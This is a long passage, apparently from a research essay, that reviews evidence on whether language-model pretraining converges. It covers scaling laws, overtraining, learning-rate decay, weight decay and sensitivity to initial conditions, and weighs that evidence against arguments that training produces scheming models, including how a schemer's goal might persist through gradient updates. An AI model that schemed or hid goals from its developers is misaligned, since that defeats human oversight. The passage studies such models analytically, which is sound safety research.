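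None of these numbers is exact, and applying 2022 data to a run of 15 trillion tokens is a big extrapolation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that ordinary regression methods fit the same data better than the formula does. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. On one set of runs, it had less than half the error when predicting the effect of more data. The exponents also vary with the type of training data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gets b = 0.236 on a collection of educational web pages. With that exponent, doubling the data would remove 15% of the data term, compared with 22% in the example, so the loss would level off more slowly.

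The choice of formula can even determine whether the estimated loss has a floor above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla formula put the floor at about 0.22. The alternative had no floor above zero and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%. Code seems unlikely to be perfectly predictable, but it is hard to estimate the floor from runs whose losses are all well above it.

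### Falling loss from one model to the next

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed the measure as a way for laboratories to compare models and set shared safety standards. The scores are for base models, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, the figure in OpenAI's chart, is the usual average loss per token.

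According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The test text is OpenAI's own held-out code, which is easier to predict than ordinary web text, so these scores aren't comparable with the 2.022 in the example.

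Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

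Each point on these charts is a different model, so the charts can't show whether any single run had levelled off. The loss can fall from one model to the next because the new one is larger, has better data or uses a better training method, even if every run ended on a plateau. A flat stretch doesn't show convergence either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

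People disagree about what the recent drop means. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it could be a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing capacity. Mowshowitz mentions worries that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and that its shape is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small.

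If a later model can predict the same code with a loss of 0.76, then the floor is no higher than that and about 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was removable, apart from any distortion from the change in tokens. Although GPT-4 may have been close to the best that its size, data and training method allowed, it was not close to the best possible predictor, and the newest models may not be either.

### Small models with a lot of data

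Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than is compute-optimal. Kim and colleagues describe about 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice when low running costs matter most. These pretraining runs should be the most likely to reach a plateau, if any do.

The table below applies the 2026 fit to some models that Springer and colleagues discuss, and to two hypothetical models at the 2022 ratio. The losses are rough, since developers use different text and tokenize it differently.

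| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss that more data could remove | Loss that only a larger model could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Imaginary small model | 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | 0.165 | 0.174 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 260 | 0.068 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.031 | 0.174 |
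| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 | 0.056 | 0.358 |

Overtraining brings a model closer to the limit for its size. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 94 times as much text as the 2022 ratio implies, and the loss that more data could remove fell from 0.165 to 0.031. Large models can't be overtrained nearly as much, because a model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,900 trillion tokens to match Llama-3-8B's ratio.

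Even OLMo-1B, the most heavily trained model in the table, was still improving. Springer and colleagues tested checkpoints (copies saved during its training) and found that longer pretraining improved its results on every task they measured. They remark that pretraining on web-scale data "rarely converges in practice". But they also found that more pretraining could make the model worse after fine-tuning.

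Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from OLMo-1B and two 7-billion-parameter models, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions or to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task, then tested the fine-tuned model on that task and on ten general benchmarks. After instruction training, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

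They did not see the effect in the 7-billion-parameter models, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, but models of that size may still show it with more training. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for these models, while OLMo-1B got worse only after about 2,500 per parameter. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger models would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

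Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as training length, because the learning rate falls during the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, and the noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Past some point, extra pretraining increased this damage by more than it lowered the original loss, so the loss after noise or fine-tuning began to rise.

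Their mathematical explanation uses a two-layer linear network that learns features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Each additional feature is one more thing a disturbance can damage. The early features improve the model enough to outweigh the added damage, but later ones are weaker, and eventually their benefit is too small to do so.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace part of the effect to the falling learning rate, which leaves the pretrained model at a point where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. They also fine-tuned models to the same loss with large and small step sizes and got qualitatively different models.

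These experiments measure lost skills rather than goals, so they provide little direct evidence about scheming. But they count against treating a nearly flat loss curve as a sign that the model has settled. OLMo-1B's score before fine-tuning was still rising slowly while its response to fine-tuning was getting worse, so the model that developers would release depended on when they stopped pretraining. The result from Rofin and colleagues is closer to the kind of path dependence that would undermine the scheming arguments, because models with the same loss differed depending on their training route.

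### A plateau from limited size

If a developer kept training Llama-3-8B on fresh text until more data made no measurable difference, the model's loss would, by the formula, settle near 1.99, still 0.174 above the floor. Whether that counts as convergence depends on what the scheming arguments require.

Pretraining may not reach the bottom of the loss, because a model too small to capture every pattern has to leave some out. Two runs could leave out different patterns and have almost the same loss. What each run learned early might affect which patterns it keeps, since replacing one with another could temporarily raise the loss.

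Limited size could even work against the simplicity argument, which assumes that the model's goal makes no difference to the loss once performance is equal. In a model with no capacity to spare, weights that encode an unnecessary goal, or the extra reasoning it requires, can't be used to predict text. The loss would then be lower for whichever model uses its weights more efficiently. That might be a schemer with a very short goal or a non-schemer with less reasoning to do, and we can't tell which from the plateau alone.

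The small models that come closest to a plateau are poor examples of the systems the arguments are about. A schemer has to understand its training process and plan around it, which probably takes a capable model. Extra data brings a small model closer to its own limit without giving it the abilities of a much larger one.

### When the text runs out

Developers may not be able to keep training only on fresh text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. After three years at those rates, a developer would have 64 times as much computation but only about 9% more text. Developers could respond by having a model rewrite existing text, a method already used for some of the strongest openly available models, or by training on the same text several times.

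Kim and colleagues studied an extreme version of the second option. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the standard amount of weight decay, repeating the data helped at first, but too many passes made the models worse on new text. Making the models larger also stopped helping, and the largest did worse than one less than half its size.

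Much stronger weight decay solved this. For each model size, Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data. The best runs made 8 or 16 passes, and the two largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Larger models then did reliably better, so they could estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

They also tried ensembles: groups of models that differ only in their random seeds, whose predictions they averaged. The best loss they could reach with each method was:

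| Method | Best loss from 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeated data with standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, estimated for an infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Estimated infinite ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Estimated infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues calculate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the last result. That figure is extrapolated from several fitted curves, but the best ensemble they actually trained, made up of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They got similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still a tiny amount compared with frontier training.

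When a small dataset is repeated, a model can again fit all of it. With 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens, there are about seven parameters for each token, enough to store the text. In these experiments, more passes kept lowering the loss on the training text even after the loss on new text had begun to rise. A developer who wants a good model therefore has to stop short of a perfect fit or use weight decay to prevent one. So even if repetition becomes normal, developers have a reason not to train to the point where inductive bias would determine which of many perfectly fitting models results.

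Heavier weight decay and many passes over the data might still move training closer to what the scheming arguments assume. Heavier decay explicitly favors small weights and erases their starting values faster, and many passes leave time for the late changes that researchers have seen in some small networks. Whether favoring small weights also favors simple goals is a separate question.

The ensembles are evidence that the runs did not all learn the same thing. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32, while a single model trained with the same settings scored about 3.71. If all eight had made identical predictions, averaging them would have changed nothing. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data gave most of the benefit. In the separate test of seeds, the final losses were nearly identical, so runs can have almost the same average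 loss and still differ in which tokens they predict well.

Kim and colleagues also compared how the loss fell during two of their runs. The run with strong weight decay had a higher loss than the standard run for most of training. Its loss became the lower of the two only near the end, as the learning rate approached zero, so a comparison halfway through would have favored the wrong run.

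## Does the learning-rate schedule settle a model or freeze it?

The late drop in loss that Kim and colleagues saw is normal in pretraining. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss falls quickly and then levels off. This levelling off doesn't show that the model has settled into a final state, because by then the steps are too small to move it far. Research on these schedules suggests that lowering the rate settles the model along directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss a lot, and largely freezes it along directions in which the loss is almost flat. The scheming arguments depend on the flat directions, because they compare models with equal loss.

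### How developers change the learning rate

Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from zero over the first few thousand steps, because large steps can destabilise an untrained network. In cosine decay, the rate then follows half a cosine wave down to its final value:

η(s) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πs/S))

Here η is the learning rate, s is the number of steps since the warm-up and S is the planned length of the decay. Because the rate depends on S from the start, developers have to decide in advance when to stop. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that extending such a run changes its schedule and that any checkpoint from the middle has already gone through part of the decay.

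Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) avoids this by keeping the rate constant after the warm-up and lowering it only in the last 10% or 20% of the run. Developers can copy the model at any point in the constant phase, lower the rate on the copy to get a finished model, and carry on training the original. Some developers, including LLM-jp-4's, lower the rate to zero, at which point the weights stop changing.

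The schedule in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines the two patterns. The model trained on 45 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, or roughly 447,000 steps.

| Phase | Learning rate | Share of tokens | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, 2,000 steps | 0 to 0.00026 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Constant, to 28 trillion tokens | 0.00026 | 62% | 79% |
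| Cosine decay, to 40 trillion | 0.00026 to 0.000026 | 27% | 19% |
| Constant, to 45 trillion | 0.000026 | 11% | 1% |

The last column shows the learning rate summed over every step of a phase, a rough measure of how far the model can move. By that measure, the model hardly moves during the final 5 trillion tokens.

### Why the loss drops when the rate falls

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by comparing the loss to a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The model is in a deep valley with steep sides, and a river runs gently downhill along the bottom. The noise in SGD keeps knocking the model up the valley walls. Larger steps knock it higher but also carry it downstream faster. When the learning rate falls, the model bounces less and drops towards the river.

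Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, work out how much loss the bouncing adds. Suppose that being a distance x from the river adds ½ax² to the loss, where a measures how steep the walls are. Each step multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and adds random noise of size ησ. The average of x², written v, stops changing when

v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ²

If ηa is small, this gives v ≈ ησ²/(2a), so the added loss is ½av ≈ ησ²/4. The steepness a cancels out, and the added loss is proportional to the learning rate.

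Liu and colleagues tested this on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. After training at a constant learning rate of 0.0006, they lowered the rate over 1,000 steps to a range of final values, η. Except at the smallest values, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110η. By this formula, bouncing adds about 0.066 to the loss at the constant rate, and most of this disappears during the short decay.

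Wen and colleagues looked for the valley directly, also with GPT-2. They measured the loss along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite walls of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line.

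They suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable text is. In an invented language, the residents of some cities almost all shared one name, while other cities had many names. Lowering the rate improved predictions mainly for the cities with many names, and predictions for the others were slightly worse than in a run with a constant rate. So the decay changes what a model predicts, mostly where the text could continue in several ways.

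### Two kinds of flat loss curve

A model can still be moving when its loss curve is flat before the decay. The bouncing adds a constant amount to the loss, and its fluctuations can mask slow progress down the river. The report on the open model OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes runs with peak learning rates up to 30 times the original setting. The higher rates did better early on and worse later, but lowering the rate to zero over 50 or 100 billion tokens brought the runs to equivalent training loss. Comparing the runs just before the decay would therefore have overstated their final differences in training loss.

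The loss curve is flat after the decay largely because the steps are small. Wen and colleagues found that models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters could still improve after the first plateau when the learning rate was raised again. They lowered the rate at 50 billion tokens, returned it to its full value, and did the same at 100 billion before a final decay at 200 billion. At each of these points, the loss was within 0.006 of that of a separate cosine run planned for that length.

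Raising the rate did not erase the effects of the earlier schedule, though. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained 600-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens with either WSD or cosine decay, then continued each model for another 50 billion, once with each schedule. The models that started with WSD ended with lower loss whichever schedule came next. Wen and colleagues suspect that spending a long time at low rates harms a model in a way its loss doesn't show. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related effect in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, which did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained without any decay.

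### The comparison with cooling

When a molten material cools slowly, its atoms have time to form a low-energy crystal, but when it cools quickly, they can get stuck in a disordered arrangement, as in glass. Liu and colleagues treat the loss as energy and the learning rate as temperature, because the loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate just as thermal energy is proportional to temperature. If the comparison held in every direction, decaying the learning rate slowly enough would bring training to the equilibrium that the scheming arguments depend on.

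The claim that the schedule settles a model holds best for the steep directions. At learning rate η, settling along a direction of steepness a takes roughly 1/(ηa) steps, so a direction 10,000 times flatter takes 10,000 times as long. In *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, Liu and Hu (2025) analyse a simple model of a valley and recommend a decay long enough to keep the bouncing between its steep walls in equilibrium, but much too short for the position along its flat floor to reach equilibrium. They caution that directions in a real network may not separate so neatly, and that few experiments have tested the idea in language models.

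Experiments that branch one run into several learning-rate schedules show the trade-off between settling and freezing. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter language model. They lowered the learning rate to zero along curves of different shapes and repeated each with the same data in different orders. Compared with curves that cut the rate early, curves that kept it high for longer gave models that differed more from one another, but averaging those models' weights gave a better model, closer in loss to one trained for longer. The best individual models came from curves between these extremes.

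The early learning-rate cuts produced agreement by leaving the models little chance to move apart. Low path dependence assumes instead that runs move freely and still end up in the same place.

The shape of the decay also matters in larger runs. *WSM* (2025) took a model trained on 7 trillion tokens, gave it another 100 billion tokens of the same data under each of several decay curves, and found that its benchmark results depended on the curve. The LLM-jp-4 developers found that the length of the decay mattered much more than whether the final rate was zero or slightly above it.

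All these branches share most of their history, so they can't show whether complete runs would agree. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that shared their early training and then saw the data in different orders. If the pair separated late enough, the loss stayed low on a straight line between the finished networks, which suggests they had ended in the same region. The shared training did not have to be long compared with the whole run. A decay near the end may therefore only determine where a model stops within a region it entered much earlier.

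### Where the cooling comparison fails

The learning rate controls a model's speed as well as its temperature, so a model with a learning rate of zero stops moving even if its loss could still fall. Liu and colleagues saw a mild form of this with GPT-2. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005, and lower final rates gave a higher loss because the rate had fallen too fast for the bouncing to die down.

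More noise in training can hold a network in place, whereas raising a material's temperature usually helps it escape its current state. Di Carlo and colleagues found paths between separately trained image classifiers along which the loss stayed low. The low-loss region around each path was narrower in the middle than at the ends. When they started a network partway along a path and restricted it to that path, noise pushed it back towards the nearer end, even over a stretch where the loss rose. The push was stronger at higher learning rates and with smaller batches. They describe crossing from one end to the other as possible but extremely unlikely.

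This push towards wide valleys is a form of inductive bias, since it can favour some points over others with equal loss. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, its force is proportional to the learning rate. Plain SGD multiplies that force by the learning rate again to set the step size, so the movement per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore cuts this movement to a hundredth. If the same rule applied to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last 5 trillion tokens would move it as far towards wider valleys as 50 billion tokens at the peak rate. DeepSeek used a different optimiser, so the figure is only an illustration.

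The simplicity argument depends on inductive bias continuing to reshape a model after its performance has stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate at that stage weakens at least one such bias, the push from the valley's width. That push may be small anyway. In GPT-2 runs with three different constant learning rates, Liu and colleagues found that the loss depended almost entirely on the summed learning rate, with little sign of the push. They note that their runs covered only early training and that the push could matter more later.

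Physicists have also looked in neural networks for ageing, the tendency of a glass to change more slowly the longer it has sat. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) reports ageing at low temperature in networks with too few parameters to fit their data and in networks with regularisation, but never in networks with more parameters than they need. Large language models can't memorise all their training text and usually train with weight decay, a form of regularisation, so they may be more like glass than the small classifiers that fit every example. Even so, slow change need not come from high barriers. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) explains that in some standard models of glass, the slowness after rapid cooling comes from nearly flat directions.

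### Saving the best data for last

Developers often change the training data as they lower the learning rate, so the loss landscape changes during the decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) calls the use of better data in the decay phase a key characteristic of WSD. A.X K2 was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens of general text, then on material about advanced knowledge and reasoning, with the decay starting at the switch (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Changing both at once makes loss curves hard to interpret. A Tamil language model's loss fell just as its developers lowered the rate, changed the data and lengthened the training passages, so they couldn't tell how much each change contributed (*Agaram 2.5B*, 2026).

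*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) isolates the effect of order by keeping the amount of data fixed and moving the examples with the highest quality scores. Pretraining runs that ended with high-scoring data did better than runs in random order, and runs that ended with low-scoring data usually did worse. Putting the highest-scoring data only at the start made little difference. In a test in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens did 3.4% better with data arranged in phases than in random order.

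The last training data may have little effect, however. Dremov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text they had already seen in training. Before the decay, the models did best on the most recent text, but after it they no longer did best on the final batches, which they had seen when the learning rate was almost zero.

A model that quickly lost the effects of its early training would depend heavily on recent data, so sensitivity to late data doesn't by itself show that early training has lasting effects. This sensitivity does count against treating pretraining as a draw from one equilibrium fixed by the whole dataset, because training on the same data in a different order gives a different result. Developers who use the same order could still get similar models.

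*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) provides better evidence that the effects of early training last. Models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had first trained on other material, such as code, mathematics or other languages. However, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty and found that the models went through the same sequence of broad phases. Differences in training stability between orders also narrowed as the models got larger. Order is therefore less likely to change the general course of training at scale, but models that go through the same broad phases could still have different goals.

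### Regular loss curves

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that training ends predictably. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or small images, each on roughly the compute-optimal amount of data. For each run, they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from the loss, divided the remainder by its value at the end of the run, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different model sizes were nearly identical. In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the scaled curves differed less across model sizes late in training than the unscaled losses of a single model size differed across random seeds.

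Part of that agreement comes from dividing each curve by its own final loss. Every curve then ends at exactly 1, whatever loss the model reached. Qiu and colleagues explain that the division cancels random differences that built up earlier in the same run, leaving mostly the noise between a given point and the end. Lowering the learning rate reduces that noise, so the late curves agree closely partly because the models can no longer change much.

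The shared curve doesn't require convergence either. Suppose the loss above the floor is the sum of a data term and a size term, as in the Chinchilla scaling law. At the compute-optimal length, the data term is a fixed multiple r of the size term. With a constant learning rate, after a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is

(r·x^(−m) + 1) / (r + 1)

where m is the exponent of the data term. Model size has dropped out, so all the curves match. But the curve is still falling at x = 1, so the runs match because they all stop at the same relative distance from the limit. When Qiu and colleagues increased the training length too quickly with model size, the match broke down.

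The regularity still suggests that a model's average loss depends predictably on size, data and schedule, so that developers can forecast it from small runs, and that chance events during training have little influence on it. But models with the same average loss can differ in other ways. OLMo 2 runs with different peak learning rates reached equivalent training loss, yet after later training on data that targeted mathematics, a high-rate setting scored 2.8 points better than a lower one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

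## How long does a run take to forget where it started?

To test whether a run's starting point still matters at the end, researchers change the starting weights and compare the final models. Their experiments show that some training recipes quickly erase the effect of the starting weights' size while others hardly reduce it, and that a tiny change to a few weights can redirect a run if it comes early enough.

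### Changing the scale of the starting weights

Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew the starting weights at random and multiplied them by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is an ordinary size. The main experiment had 6,250 runs, covering every combination of 25 scales, five optimisers (versions of the training algorithm), five batch sizes and ten seeds. Each run lasted 300 epochs, and the learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve.

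With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every scale. Average accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The runs that started with large weights also ended with large weights.

To test whether these runs were too short, Das and colleagues extended some of them to 5,000 epochs, using only one seed and a constant learning rate. The spread barely changed. Larger learning rates and a penalty on large weights reduced it much more, as shown below.

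| Training recipe | Spread with batches of 16 (points) | Spread with batches of 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same rate for 5,000 epochs | 21.9 | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty of 0.01 on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

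With batches of 128, AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points, close to Adam's. Weight decay can't explain all of this, because Adam ran without any.

SGD can also remove the starting scale's effect on test accuracy. Das and colleagues used a well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. With batches of 128, the smallest and largest starting scales gave the same test accuracy, 94.2%. So the low-rate SGD runs are an extreme case, useful for diagnosis, and people who want a good image classifier wouldn't train one that way.

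In some runs, forgetting happened after the network had fitted the data. Starting from the largest scale with batches of 128, Adam fitted the training images after about 15 epochs, when its accuracy on a separate validation set was 79.9%. At its best checkpoint, around epoch 56, validation accuracy was 85.1%. SGD took about 79 epochs to fit the images, when its validation accuracy was 59.5%, and had reached only 61.2% by epoch 300.

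### Three clocks

Why do 5,000 epochs at a low learning rate achieve so little? Das and colleagues explain it with a network that has just two weights, a and b, and computes their product. Suppose the target is y, so that the loss is (ab − y)², and write g for 2(ab − y). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Multiplying this out gives

new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) · (1 − η²g²)

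At the start of training, a² − b² measures how unevenly the weights are split between a and b. The loss depends only on the product ab, so pairs with different values of a² − b² can have the same loss. If the steps were infinitely small, a² − b² would keep its starting value for ever. With real steps it shrinks, but only at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate, and it stops shrinking once the network fits the data, because g is then zero. Smaller batches help it keep shrinking because their noisier gradients keep g away from zero.

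Weight decay and Adam both avoid this bottleneck. Weight decay shrinks a and b directly, whatever the value of g. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which disrupts the cancellation that preserved a² − b². Das and colleagues therefore propose three clocks, each a running total over the steps of a run. In these clocks, b is the batch size rather than a weight, and λ is the strength of the penalty or weight decay.

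| Source of forgetting | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise and finite steps in SGD | Ση² / b |
| Weight decay or a penalty on large weights | λΣη |
| Adam and similar optimisers | Ση |

In the low-rate SGD runs with batches of 128, the first clock reached about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reached about 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the spread fell to 9.7 points. It would take the low-rate runs nearly two million epochs to reach 4.7.

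There is a similar threshold on the weight-decay clock. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the spread was 17.4 points at a reading of 0.94 and less than one point at 4.7. All these readings are calculated without the fall in learning rate, which would roughly halve those on the second clock. Das and colleagues also measured how steeply accuracy depended on starting scale at each epoch. The curves for five batch sizes roughly lined up when plotted against the appropriate clock instead of epochs.

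The clocks come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results without claiming a theorem about real networks. Their test is also narrow, because it varies only the overall scale of the starting weights and averages test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale. Even if the particular random starting weights completely determined which photographs a network got wrong, the measured memory would be zero as long as average accuracy was the same at every scale.

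### The clock in a large language model

Weight decay in AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, apart from whatever the gradient does. Over a whole run, the share of a starting weight that survives is the product of these factors, or approximately

exp(−λΣη)

The published learning rate schedule of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gives a realistic value for Ση of about 90, summed over roughly 447,000 steps. If λ is 0.1, a common choice for large language models, then λΣη is about 9, and weight decay leaves exp(−9), or roughly 1/8,000, of each starting weight it applies to.

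The relaxation time is the amount of training that shrinks the influence of the start by a factor of about 2.7. At the peak learning rate of 0.00026, it is 1/(0.1 × 0.00026), or about 38,000 steps, which is 3.9 trillion tokens in this run. The full 45 trillion tokens contain only about nine relaxation times because the learning rate falls in the second half. A run that stopped after 4 trillion tokens at the peak rate would keep more than a third of each starting weight. The influence that remains therefore depends on a run's settings as well as its size.

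By this measure, long pretraining runs forget their starting values thoroughly. The other two clocks probably help too. Large developers use AdamW or Muon rather than plain SGD. A language model also never fits its text perfectly, so its gradients don't fade as they do in the two-weight network.

Weight decay erases much less of the starting point in later stages of training. Suppose a fine-tuning run makes 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same weight decay. λΣη is then 0.01, so weight decay alone leaves 99% of each pretrained weight. If fine-tuning changes what the pretrained model learned, the change has to come from the gradients.

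### Why early structure can outlast the starting values

Pretraining can preserve useful features that the model learned early on, even though weight decay shrinks early updates at the same rate as starting values. When decay weakens a useful feature, the model's predictions get slightly worse, and the next gradients build the feature up again. Without this rebuilding, nearly all early features would disappear. With it, a feature can last long after the updates that first created it have decayed.

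The two-weight network shows how training can erase the weights' starting sizes while their starting signs still determine where it ends. If the target is 1, training can end with both weights near 1 or both near −1. Weight decay removes any imbalance between them. But if both weights start with the same sign, small steps preserve that sign however long training lasts. These two end states compute the same function, but nothing guarantees that the possible end states of a large network will.

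Early features can also prevent alternatives from developing, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists among the possible causes of high path dependence. Once a feature handles part of the task, little error remains in that part, so the gradient does little to strengthen a competing feature.

A model's goal could persist in the same way. If a goal produces the behaviour that training rewards, weakening it lowers performance, and the gradients restore it. This would apply to a schemer's goal as well as one the developers intended. Weight decay alone would erode a goal only if the goal had stopped contributing to behaviour.

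### Nudging a run at different moments

In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much a small disturbance matters at different points in training. They trained a network for a while, made a copy, and changed the copy's weights slightly. Then they trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. Any difference between the finished networks had to come from that change.

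Some of the disturbances were random noise. Others imitated one extra training step on a random batch, scaled up or down. Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks in four ways:

- They measured the distance between the two sets of weights.
- They measured the "barrier", which is how far the loss rises on a straight line between the two networks.
- They measured the barrier again after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as well as they could, since reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes.
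- They compared how the two networks represent the same images in one of their last layers.

For a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a disturbance at the very start of just 0.01% of the size of the starting weights caused a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only disturbances as large as about 10% of the starting size still produced a barrier.

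A barrier shows that the networks ended in separate valleys, but separate valleys could contain equivalent networks. Kwok and colleagues argue that these networks did differ. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, and pairs with higher barriers between them also represented images less similarly. Averaging the outputs of a disturbed and an undisturbed image classifier improved accuracy more when their representations differed more, so the two were probably making different mistakes. We can't tell from this whether the networks differed in any broad way, such as one using colour and the other shape.

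Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier between networks grew exponentially during training. Despite the name, they didn't find chaos of the kind seen in weather, where a small disturbance grows exponentially. The start of training is special because the network has not yet settled into a valley, which it mostly does after a short time.

Longer warm-up, larger batches and a wide, shallow network all made training less sensitive, but no combination Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the start. Adam and weight decay made it worse, which seems to contradict Das and colleagues' finding that both help a network forget its starting point. Both results can be right, because Das and colleagues averaged over many random starts and tested whether a broad property of the start changed the average result, while Kwok and colleagues followed individual runs.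 A recipe can make the starting scale irrelevant to average accuracy while each run's exact endpoint still depends on chance events in its first few steps.

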